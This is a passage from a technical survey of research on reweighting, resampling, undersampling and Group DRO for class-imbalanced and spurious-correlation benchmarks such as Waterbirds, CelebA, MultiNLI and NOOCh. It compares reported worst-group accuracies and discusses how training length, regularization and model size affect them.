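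Weighting can even make the learned features worse. Obuchi and Tanaka (2024), in *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?*, study two clusters with equal variance and a boundary equidistant from their centers. The direction between the centers is best estimated without reweighting or resampling, however imbalanced the labels are. Because of the symmetry, reversing the sign of every input with the second label turns the two clusters into one. Each example is then equally informative about the center, so unequal weights only add noise. The derivation uses the replica method from physics, which isn't mathematically rigorous, but simulations agree closely with it. The result supports training a network on the original data and rebalancing only its last layer.

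*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) weakens the case for discarding data when there are nearly as many features as examples. In low dimensions a few extreme examples determine the boundary, but in high dimensions a large part of the rare class can do so. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a rare class of 15%, more than half of the rare training examples ended up exactly on the margin. The scores of new rare examples are more spread out, and many fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Undersampling would leave about 3,000 examples for the 4,000 features, which should make the boundary's direction less accurate. Lyu and colleagues instead keep every example and use the class sizes in the loss to give the rare class a larger margin. Their model has two classes and no spurious attribute, so whether undersampling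 by group helps in high dimensions remains open.

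## Controlled experiments on training length, regularization and model size

The theory predicts that example weights lose their effect on a network that fits all its training data. Its proofs don't cover ordinary networks, so we need experiments to find out whether those networks behave the same way. The most useful experiments keep the data fixed and change one training condition at a time.

### Training for 1,000 epochs

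In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs, and ran each from nine random starting points for 1,000 epochs. The classes were already balanced, so the weights could only bias the network toward one class. The share of test images it classified as dogs measures the size of that bias.

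Early in training, the weights changed this share a great deal. The differences then shrank, and for most weightings the final share was indistinguishable from the unweighted network's. Byrd and Lipton saw the same pattern with cars and trucks, with the Adam optimizer instead of plain gradient descent, and with BERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning.

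Models with similar shares could still label individual images differently, so the study also compared their labels image by image. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of models that had the same weighting but different random seeds. Changing the weight ratio by a factor of 65,536 therefore produced no more disagreement than changing the seed.

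Byrd and Lipton got the 82% by comparing majority votes over the nine runs of each weighting, which removes much of the random variation, while the 78% compares single runs. This difference could hide a small effect of the weights. Some agreement is also expected by chance, since two classifiers that are each right 82.5% of the time, about the middle of the range here, would agree on 71% of images even if their errors were unrelated. The shares of images classified as dogs are better evidence, because a lasting push toward one class would change them.

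The effect of the weights took much longer to fade than most training runs last. The shares began to converge only long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but its shares took over 100 epochs to settle with the more extreme weights. In another test, with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, Byrd and Lipton weighted the loss to match a test set with different class frequencies. Weighting helped at first and then the benefit wore off, but some networks needed 200 epochs to converge, compared with 10 in an earlier study. Weights can therefore still work in a short run, as the slow 1/log t rate in the theory suggests.

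Byrd and Lipton tested whether the weights had little effect because cats and dogs are almost perfectly distinguishable, which would make the best possible classifier the same under any weighting. They flipped 5% of the labels in each class, and the weights still had little effect because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

### Regularization and deleted examples

L2 regularization, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, restored part of the effect of weighting. In the theory's margin calculation, a weight of 256 shifts the margin by log 256, or about 5.5, and the penalty may have helped by keeping margins from growing so large that this shift is negligible. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each step but doesn't penalize large parameters, didn't restore the effect.

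Importance weights still affected a residual network after 1,000 epochs when it used batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. Without batch normalization, the network behaved like the ordinary convolutional one. Byrd and Lipton could not explain this difference. The final layer's parameters grew large even with batch normalization, so the mechanism is probably not the same as for L2 regularization.

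Relying on the L2 penalty is a problem in practice because the strength of the penalty determines how much effect a weight of 10 has. The importance-weighting identity gives the weight but doesn't show how to choose the penalty strength.

Deleting examples had a clearer effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed images of one animal from the training set, the networks classified more test images as the other animal, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. This shows that a trained network's predictions depend on which examples are present even when they don't depend on how those examples are weighted. It does not test undersampling as a remedy, because the deletions created the imbalance.

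### Group DRO with and without strong regularization

Group DRO changes its weights during training, but it has the same problem. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ERM under standard settings, with early stopping, and with an L2 penalty 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default on CelebA. All figures in the table are worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Condition | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
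|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong L2 | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
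| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

Under standard settings, both methods fit nearly every training example, and their worst-group test accuracy is about equally poor on CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO's worst-group test accuracy is 17 points higher, although both models have perfect training accuracy. The ResNet-50 in these experiments used batch normalization and a default L2 penalty and was trained for a finite time, any of which could have preserved some effect of the weights.

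Regularization alone does not protect rare groups. The strong penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%. When a model can't fit everything, ERM puts most of the errors in the rare groups. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for ERM, in which relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on data like the training data. Group DRO gives more weight to the rare groups' errors, and regularization then keeps accuracy for those groups on new images closer to their training accuracy.

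ERM can do better than the early-stopping rows show, because both methods stopped after the same small number of epochs. Sagawa and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, choosing the penalty and stopping point for each method on validation data. They included resampling by group as a third method.

| Dataset | ERM | Resampling by group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
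| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, resampling with fixed proportions achieves most of the improvement, and Group DRO adds another 3 to 6 points. On MultiNLI, resampling does worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasizes the rare group at the expense of the others. The comparison may understate ERM's performance, since Idrissi and colleagues later tuned ERM to a much higher score on Waterbirds.

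Under strong regularization, small groups still have a larger gap between training and test accuracy than large groups. For Group DRO on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. The C/√n_g adjustment for small groups raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. The strong L2 penalty didn't help BERT on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

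### Larger models under reweighting and undersampling

A larger model can fit its training data more easily, so increasing model size might have the opposite effect to regularization. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in 2020 by varying only model size, with group reweighting in every run. On CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet-10 from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they passed images through a fixed pretrained network, computed 1 to 10,000 random features from its output, and trained a linear classifier on those features.

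| Dataset and model | Method | Worst-group accuracy, training | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | Reweighting | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA, wide enough to fit all the data | Reweighting | 100% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | Reweighting | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds, enough features to fit all the data | Reweighting | 100% | 57.6% at best |

Average accuracy improved as the models grew, so anyone choosing a model by average accuracy would have picked one that failed on the rare groups. Models trained without weighting had low accuracy on the worst group at every model size.

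Undersampling by group reversed the trend, so larger models did better both on average and on the worst group. On CelebA, a large model trained on 3.4% of the data reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, more than 10 points above the best reweighted model, with almost the same average accuracy.

To find out why, Sagawa and colleagues built a synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either +1 or −1. The two are equal in 90% of the examples. The input consists of 100 core features, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and variance 100, and 100 spurious features with mean a and variance 1, so the spurious features are much less noisy. A small model reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while very large ones leveled off at about 45%. When they replaced the spurious signal with noise, large models did best.

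They explain the result by the number of examples a model has to memorize, and a rough count for this dataset fits the explanation. Averaging the 100 core features leaves noise with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of ±1, so a rule based on them gets about 16% of the examples wrong, or 476 of the 3,000. A rule based on the spurious features identifies a almost perfectly and fails only on the 300 examples where a and y differ. A model that can memorize exceptions therefore has fewer to memorize if it uses the spurious features. If a and y differ in half the examples, the spurious rule has 1,500 exceptions, and the core rule leaves fewer to memorize. In the simulations, larger models did help the worst group when the groups were balanced.

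The count also explains why undersampling differs from reweighting. Undersampling removes examples that follow the spurious correlation, so there are fewer exceptions to the core rule but just as many to the spurious rule. Reweighting changes neither number.

Sagawa and colleagues turned this argument into a proof for a simpler linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles, so the model can memorize an example by adding a multiple of its noise vector to the parameters. This corrects that example's score and barely changes the others. Each memorized example adds to the squared length of the parameter vector.

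The maximum-margin classifier that training approaches, with or without weights, is also the shortest parameter vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, up to a change of scale. If the model uses only the spurious feature, a squared length of

γ_1² + γ_2 n_min / σ²_noise

is enough, where n_min is the number of minority examples, σ²_noise is the typical squared length of a noise vector, and γ_1 and γ_2 are constants. If it uses only the core feature, the squared length is at least

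γ_3 n / σ²_noise

for another constant γ_3, because noise in the core feature forces it to memorize a fixed share of all n examples. When n_min is small enough compared with n, the spurious solution is shorter and training prefers it.

The full theorem also covers models that use both features. With enough noise features, worst-group accuracy is at most one third, while a model without noise features can exceed three quarters when trained with reweighting on a very large dataset. But the theorem's conditions are extreme: at most one in 2,001 training examples can be from the minority, and there must be at least 100 minority examples, so the training set needs over 200,000 examples. The spurious feature must also be nearly free of noise. Waterbirds doesn't meet these conditions, since 5% of its images go against the correlation. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, but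 the evidence that it matters on real images comes from the experiments.

### Long fine-tuning with balanced labels

The fading effect of reweighting can be a practical problem even for standard pretrained models. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a modern image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. They used undersampling (which they call subsetting), resampling (upsampling) and reweighting (upweighting), all by label. They trained without early stopping until the loss was close to zero, which on CelebA took about three times as many steps as usual.

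On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under resampling and reweighting collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing. Labels in these datasets are more imbalanced (5.7 to 1 and 7.9 to 1) than in Waterbirds (3.3 to 1). LaBonte and colleagues think the models overfit the rare group within the rare label, such as blond men, because each of its examples counts so heavily. Repetition can't be the whole cause, since reweighting uses each example no more often than ERM does and accuracy still collapses. The outcome also resembles Byrd and Lipton's observation that a weighted model gradually becomes similar to an unweighted one. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

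Well-timed early stopping seems to prevent most of the collapse, which may be why earlier researchers missed it. According to LaBonte and colleagues, Idrissi and colleagues saw such a collapse only with a linear classifier on synthetic data, and got good results from resampling on real data after extensive tuning with group labels.

The effect of undersampling by label depended on whether the rare groups were in the smaller or the larger class. It helped on CelebA, where it keeps all the blond men, who are in the smaller class, and roughly triples their share of the data. On Waterbirds it reduced worst-group accuracy because it discards most of the landbirds on water, a small group in the larger class.

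LaBonte and colleagues also combined two methods, first discarding part of the larger class and then resampling the remaining data to equal class proportions. This combination gave the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%, after reducing the class ratio to 2:1) and CivilComments (77.6%, after reducing it to 3:1). On CelebA, plain undersampling did better, at 74.1%.

The collapse can still occur when the groups are known. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment balancing by group instead of by label, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Resampling and reweighting again lost much of their worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments, and reweighting also failed on MultiNLI. Undersampling by group did well on Waterbirds, unlike undersampling by label.

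### Model size in pretrained networks

The 2020 results suggest that large models are a risk for rare groups, but *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) is more favorable to large pretrained models. It compares image networks and BERT models of different sizes, trained without any balancing. Larger pretrained models did better on the worst group or about equally well. Among models that started from random parameters, size made hardly any difference.

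LaBonte and colleagues reran the ResNet part of this comparison with balanced labels. On Waterbirds, balancing considerably increased the benefit of using larger models. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at every model size but didn't change the trend across sizes.

They then fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and five of BERT, with about 3 million to 109 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gains reached 12 points among models that fit all their training data and 40 points among those that didn't. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed level or fell as models grew, and it fell most on CivilComments.

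The effect of increasing model size beyond the point of 100% training accuracy varied by dataset. Waterbirds and CelebA models kept improving well beyond that point, while CivilComments models got slightly worse. These results are consistent with the finding that larger models do worse under reweighting, since the suitable method often discarded data. The models also started from pretrained features, which may make the core signal easier to use.

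BERT never reached 100% training accuracy on MultiNLI at any size. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that this is one reason size helps so much on language tasks, but the evidence is weak. The BERT model in the Group DRO experiments reached 99.9% training accuracy on the same dataset, about 200 examples short of a complete fit, and still had a worst-group accuracy of 65.7%. Part of the gain from size may come from larger language models being better at a difficult task.

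### How far fine-tuning is from the theory

The theory correctly predicts that the effect of weights fades, that an L2 penalty preserves some of it, and that deleting examples works differently from lowering their weights. It is less useful for predicting the result of a particular fine-tuning run, because most runs end long before the limit the theorems describe.

The theory should apply most easily to retraining only the last layer of a network, since this amounts to fitting a linear classifier on fixed features. Hill and colleagues retrained the last layer without regularization and compared the result with the maximum-margin classifier. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained layer had not converged to that classifier. The smallest margin in a group also predicted that group's test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53 across groups and datasets.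 The maximum-margin boundary is therefore a poor description of what a run of normal length produces.

The experiments also tested for neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples with the same label converge to a single point. Theories that treat each example's features as free parameters often predict this collapse after long training. It did not happen within the usual number of steps on any of the four datasets, or even after more than three times as many. The features remained about as spread out on the training data as on held-out data.

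Ordinary fine-tuning departs from the assumptions in other ways. It starts from pretrained features that already contain much of the core signal, and those features change during training, unlike those in the wide-network theorems of Zhai and colleagues. Default settings often include batch normalization or an L2 penalty, and both preserve some effect of the example weights. Two runs with the same data and example weights can therefore end with very different worst-group accuracy if they differ in one of these settings.

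The experiments also did not test the largest pretrained models. LaBonte and colleagues trained networks with up to 109 million parameters, and the 2025 follow-up used models of similar size or smaller. The follow-up repeated the image experiments with Swin-Tiny, a transformer about as large as ResNet-50, and got matching results, so the findings do not depend on convolutional networks. It is unclear whether they hold for models with billions of parameters, which may fit a small fine-tuning set within a few epochs but start with much better features.

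## Comparisons that separate group information from the weighting scheme

Unlike ERM, group DRO receives group labels and uses them to train on the worst group's loss, so comparing the two methods can't show whether the gain comes from the labels or from how they are used. Separating the two requires comparing methods that use the same information in different ways, and methods that apply the same weighting scheme to different information. Two studies, one by Madras and Zemel and one by Idrissi and colleagues, each tested enough methods to make some of these comparisons.

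| Scheme | No balancing information | Label frequencies | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight the loss | Focal loss (Madras and Zemel) | Madras and Zemel | Madras and Zemel |
| Resample | Just Train Twice (Idrissi and colleagues) | Both | Both |
| Undersample | Neither | Idrissi and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues |
| Optimize the worst case | CVaR (Madras and Zemel) | Neither | Group DRO (both) |

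Just Train Twice repeats the training examples that a first model gets wrong. Madras and Zemel also tested invariant risk minimization (IRM), which uses group labels to penalize a network when different groups would need different final classifiers.

### Hard positives and hard negatives in photographs

Madras and Zemel turned each COCO-Stuff category into a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether an image contains a boat. They called images with the object but not its usual surroundings, or context, hard positives, and images with the context but not the object hard negatives. They defined context in two ways.

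The co-occurrence criterion uses the outlines annotators drew around objects and background regions. For an object Y and another category C, it takes all training images that contain Y and averages the area of C minus the area of Y, as shares of the image. If the result is above 0.05, C counts as a context cue for Y. Roads are a cue for cars, dining tables for bowls and grass for cows. The cue has to be larger than the object because a network gains little from a cue that is harder to detect than the object. Every cue covers less than 10% of the image in a hard positive, while at least one covers more than 10% in a hard negative.

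The gist criterion represents each image by the average of its five caption vectors, which a language model produces. It compares this average with the mean vector of all training images that contain the object. Images that contain the object but have low similarity to this mean are hard positives, and images that lack the object but have high similarity are hard negatives. Madras and Zemel set the cutoffs so that each task had as many hard examples as under the co-occurrence criterion.

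The two criteria can give different results for the same image. An image of cows on pavement is a hard positive by co-occurrence, because there is no grass, but not by gist, because cows are its subject. An image of white cows on a grassy field behind a giraffe is a hard positive by gist only.

The benchmark, NOOCh, keeps 12 tasks on which ERM's loss was much higher on hard examples than on average. Hard examples are not always rare. In the test set, 1,539 of the 2,585 photographs with cars are hard positives, compared with 55 of the 451 with kites.

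For the methods that need group labels, Madras and Zemel made four groups per task, based on whether the object and its strongest context cue were each present. These groups come from the same annotations as the co-occurrence criterion, so they match the co-occurrence test closely but the gist test less well.

### How well each method ranks hard examples

The main measure is AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, so chance is 0.5. On hard examples, a model that used only context would score far below chance, because the negatives have the context that is usual for positives. The table shows the average AUC over the 12 tasks and results on Waterbirds, where the hard examples are birds on unusual backgrounds.

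| Information | Method | AUC, co-occurrence | AUC, gist | AUC, Waterbirds | Worst-group error, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | 0.865 | 0.826 | 0.691 | 0.400 |
| None | Focal loss | 0.857 | 0.815 | 0.506 | 0.402 |
| None | CVaR | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.703 | 0.354 |
| Labels | Reweighting | 0.870 | 0.830 | 0.657 | 0.361 |
| Labels | Resampling | 0.869 | 0.832 | 0.701 | 0.336 |
| Groups | Reweighting | 0.905 | 0.849 | 0.744 | 0.233 |
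| Groups | Resampling | 0.888 | 0.847 | 0.778 | 0.146 |
| Groups | Group DRO | 0.911 | 0.849 | 0.929 | 0.108 |
| Groups | IRM | 0.899 | 0.844 | 0.788 | 0.127 |

Under the co-occurrence criterion, reweighting by group instead of by label raises AUC by 0.035. Keeping the group labels and replacing reweighting with Group DRO adds only 0.006. Madras and Zemel conclude that access to group information matters more than the algorithm.

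Group DRO and group reweighting differ little on average, but they differ more on some tasks. Their AUCs are within 0.013 of each other on nine tasks, but Group DRO is 0.058 better on backpacks, 0.050 better on ties and 0.054 worse on cups. The choice of scheme can therefore matter for a single task, even though neither is consistently better.

How group information is used in training also matters. Madras and Zemel used the same annotations to train a second network output to predict the strongest context cue, but the result was almost identical to ERM.

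Madras and Zemel tried weight exponents up to 2 for group reweighting but only up to 1 for label reweighting and both kinds of resampling, so some of group reweighting's lead over those methods may come from stronger weights.

Under the gist criterion, Group DRO's advantage over ERM falls from 0.046 to 0.023. ERM does better than both Group DRO and IRM on a photograph of cows behind a giraffe, because the cows are standing on grass, which is a helpful cue. On Waterbirds, where the groups describe the shift exactly, Group DRO's AUC is 0.14 higher than the next best method's. Madras and Zemel suggest that semi-synthetic datasets like Waterbirds may overestimate how well group methods work.

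### Errors, likelihood and calibration

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure the main effect of label weights. With unlimited training data, a weight of w on the positives multiplies the predicted odds of every image by w. This preserves the order but moves more images across the decision threshold. Boats appear in 2.6% of the test images, and at that frequency full label weights would make each positive count 37 times as much as a negative.

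Error rates do show this effect. The table gives average error rates under the co-occurrence criterion for five tasks (boats, airplanes, surfboards, ties and kites) and the average cross-entropy on hard positives for all 12 tasks.

| Information | Method | Error, hard positives | Error, hard negatives | Cross-entropy, hard positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | 41.6% | 1.7% | 1.61 |
| None | Focal loss | 22.2% | 21.2% | 0.41 |
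| None | CVaR | 42.2% | 1.2% | 0.97 |
| Labels | Reweighting | 22.6% | 12.5% | 0.55 |
| Labels | Resampling | 38.1% | 2.7% | 1.40 |
| Groups | Reweighting | 31.1% | 3.0% | 0.82 |
| Groups | Resampling | 38.3% | 1.6% | 1.34 |
| Groups | Group DRO | 18.4% | 9.4% | 0.42 |
| Groups | IRM | 20.7% | 13.5% | 0.49 |

Label reweighting cuts the error on hard positives by almost half but makes errors on hard negatives about seven times as common. It does better than group reweighting when measured by cross-entropy on hard positives, but worse when measured by AUC.

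The results for boats show what group labels add. Label reweighting lowers the error on hard positives from 35% to 18% but raises the error on hard negatives from 5% to 27%. Group reweighting lowers the error on hard positives to 20% and raises the error on hard negatives only to 6%, which changing the threshold alone could not do.

Changing the threshold doesn't require weighted training. Menon, Rawat and Kumar report in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* (2021) that, in certain settings, moving the threshold or retraining the last layer of a trained network improves accuracy on its worst-performing group.

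In theory, focal loss makes predictions less confident without changing which label is more likely, yet here the model trained with it wrongly detected boats in 62% of the hard negatives. Its error rates on hard positives are close to those of label reweighting, with both at 5.4% on airplanes and 20.6% on kites. The code may have included a class weight, as Lin and colleagues' version of focal loss does, although the formula in the paper has none. If so, much of the improvement on hard positives came from label weighting. The experiments also used γ values only up to 1, while Lin and colleagues got their best results with 2.

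CVaR lowered the loss on hard positives without reducing errors. On cups, its average loss was 0.70 on hard positives and 0.67 on hard negatives. A model that gives every image a probability of one half has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, so CVaR's predicted probabilities on these images were probably close to one half, a weakness that the theory predicts.

Madras and Zemel measured calibration as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. CVaR had by far the largest gap. ERM and label resampling had the smallest on both hard and easy examples, and group methods were not better calibrated even on the hard ones. Focal loss had an average gap of 11 percentage points on easy examples, compared with at most 0.3 points for ERM on backpacks and kites. These ERM models had little of the overconfidence that focal loss offset in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments.

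### Seven methods on four datasets

Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and any method-specific settings, and trained each combination five times. They kept the combination and stopping epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows average worst-group accuracy on test data.

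| Information in training | Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| None | Just Train Twice | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Labels | Resampling | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Labels | Undersampling | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Groups | Resampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
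| Groups | Undersampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Groups | Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

The three methods that use group labels have the highest averages and are within about 2 points of one another. Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Without that dataset, Group DRO and group resampling both average 81.3%, and group undersampling averages 82.2%. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) also found little difference among good schemes, reporting high and stable worst-group accuracy across benchmarks for reweighting, resampling, Group DRO and CRT, which retrains the final classifier.

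The weighting scheme clearly matters on MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 78.0% while resampling and undersampling with the same group labels reached about 69%. Sagawa and colleagues had found a similar gap, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of one hyperparameter search. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Few sentences contain a negation word, so the spurious correlation is mild, and undersampling by group removes it by discarding all but 9,126 of the 206,175 examples. Group DRO can use less extreme weights. Neither study tested milder fixed weights on MultiNLI, so it isn't clear whether group DRO does better because it adapts the weights during training or because the weights it reaches are better.

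Undersampling by label did worse than ERM on average, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it. They suggest that it may discard nearly all of a small group. That could explain some of the drop on Waterbirds, but it is a poor explanation for CivilComments, where undersampling by label keeps every toxic comment and about 11,600 non-toxic comments that mention an identity, yet worst-group accuracy fell by 10 points.

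MultiNLI also gives a rough idea of how noisy the comparison is. Its labels are almost perfectly balanced, so undersampling by label discards only 309 examples and is practically the same as ERM, yet it scored 2.7 points lower. The random hyperparameter search can evidently produce differences of that size, so a 2-point gap on one dataset is weak evidence that one method is better.

Methods that used group labels were also less sensitive to tuning. Among the 50 combinations, the five best were within about 1.5 points of one another on average for each of these methods, compared with 3.6 points for ERM and 7.7 for label resampling. On CivilComments, the five best for label resampling ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%. With a smaller search budget, using group labels in training would probably have made a larger difference.

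### Removing group labels from validation

All seven methods, including the four that trained without group labels, used those labels to choose hyperparameters and stopping points. Idrissi and colleagues measured how much this mattered by repeating the selection with average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. In a separate test, they again selected by worst-group accuracy but considered only models with weak regularization, meaning a small weight decay and no early stopping. The table gives the test scores, averaged over the four datasets.

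| Information in training | Method | Full selection | No group labels in validation | Weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 64.1% |
| None | Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% | 64.2% |
| Labels | Resampling | 76.2% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Labels | Undersampling | 69.6% | 45.2% | 61.1% |
| Groups | Resampling | 78.4% | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| Groups | Undersampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
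| Groups | Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 70.2% |

Removing group labels from validation lowers performance by 10 to 24 points. ERM with group labels only in validation reaches 73.5%, higher than any method with group labels only in training. This is the main evidence for the paper's claim that group information matters most for model selection. Anyone with group labels for the training set could hold some out for validation, so the middle column is mainly useful for measuring what the validation labels contribute.

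The weighting scheme matters more when model selection is poor. With full selection, the three group methods are about 2 points apart. Without group labels in validation, the range is 7 points, and with weak regularization it is 11. Group undersampling loses 1.5 points under weak regularization, while group resampling loses 12 and falls below label resampling. This agrees with the theory and the long training runs, in which weights lose their effect but undersampling permanently removes examples.

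Some of this stability may come from shorter training. Undersampling leaves 224 images in Waterbirds, so if the number of epochs stays the same, 360 epochs on those images amount to only 17 on the full dataset. Shorter training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since group undersampling also did well on Waterbirds when Hill, LaBonte and colleagues trained for longer than usual.

Idrissi and colleagues propose that resampling with early stopping works partly because it resembles undersampling, in that the model sees rare examples many times before it has seen all the common ones. They calculate that the best group-resampling model on CelebA stops after three epochs and has seen 44% of the majority examples. But if each epoch draws as many images as the dataset contains, the model would have seen 44% after one epoch, about 83% after three, and about 97% after 6.2, the stopping point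 listed for the best model. The argument is stronger for Waterbirds, where the best model stopped after three epochs and would have seen about 64% of the landbirds on land.

### Two results for ERM on Waterbirds

Madras and Zemel report a worst-group error of 0.40 for ERM on Waterbirds, while Idrissi and colleagues report about 0.145, though both fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50. Their results for Group DRO are much closer, so how much Group DRO appears to help depends mostly on how well ERM does. Two other studies, including *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), confirm the pattern. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

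| Study | ERM | Group DRO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madras and Zemel | 60.0% | 89.2% | 29.2 points |
| Sagawa and colleagues, after a grid search | 63.7% | 91.4% | 27.7 points |
| *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* | 74.9% | 82.2% | 7.3 points |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 1.6 points |

The difference in metrics doesn't explain the discrepancy. Madras and Zemel report the higher error of the two groups of birds on unusual backgrounds, while Idrissi and colleagues report the highest error of all four groups. Adding groups can't lower the worst error, so the 0.40 would stay the same or rise under the four-group metric.

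Tuning and stopping are more likely causes. Madras and Zemel list no ERM settings to tune. Their general settings were a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 32, and they stopped training when the validation loss had not improved for three epochs. Idrissi and colleagues chose the best of 50 combinations and trained for up to 360 epochs. Their best ERM model used the same learning rate but a batch size of 4. It came from around epoch 257, after roughly 309,000 updates. Average validation loss can stop improving long before accuracy on a rare group does. Sagawa and colleagues also found that ERM did far worse on the rare groups of Waterbirds when training stopped early.

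Longer training and better selection can't fully explain the gap, though, because the 63.7% in the table also comes from a search over stopping points and penalties, but with a batch size of 128. Smaller batches make each update noisier, much as a higher learning rate does, and *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) finds that high learning rates make ordinary training more robust to spurious correlations. It attributes this to implicit reweighting, in which the losses on examples that contradict the correlation come to dominate training. Batch size could therefore explain much of the gap, but testing this would require changing only the batch size.

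Data augmentation may matter too. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) lists 63.7% for ERM and 80.7% for ERM with augmentation. However, the 63.7% and its standard deviation exactly match those in the Group DRO paper. The 2022 paper probably copied its baseline from there, in which case the 17-point difference would include the effects of other changes in training. Madras and Zemel found that random crops, flips and similar transformations did not improve ERM.

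### How much of the gain comes from group information

Based on the averages in the two studies, Group DRO's gain over ERM divides roughly into three steps: balancing by label, balancing by group instead, and replacing group balancing with worst-case training. The second step switches from label to group information under the same weighting scheme, and the third changes only the scheme. In the table, 0.01 of AUC counts as one point.

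| Comparison | Balance by label | Switch to groups | Switch to Group DRO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOOCh, co-occurrence, reweighting | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| NOOCh, co-occurrence, resampling | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| NOOCh, gist, reweighting | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| NOOCh, gist, resampling | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Waterbirds accuracy in Madras and Zemel, reweighting | 3.9 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 29.2 |
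| Waterbirds accuracy in Madras and Zemel, resampling | 6.4 | 19.0 | 3.8 | 29.2 |
| Idrissi and colleagues, four datasets, resampling | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 7.0 |
| Idrissi and colleagues, without MultiNLI, resampling | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 5.8 |

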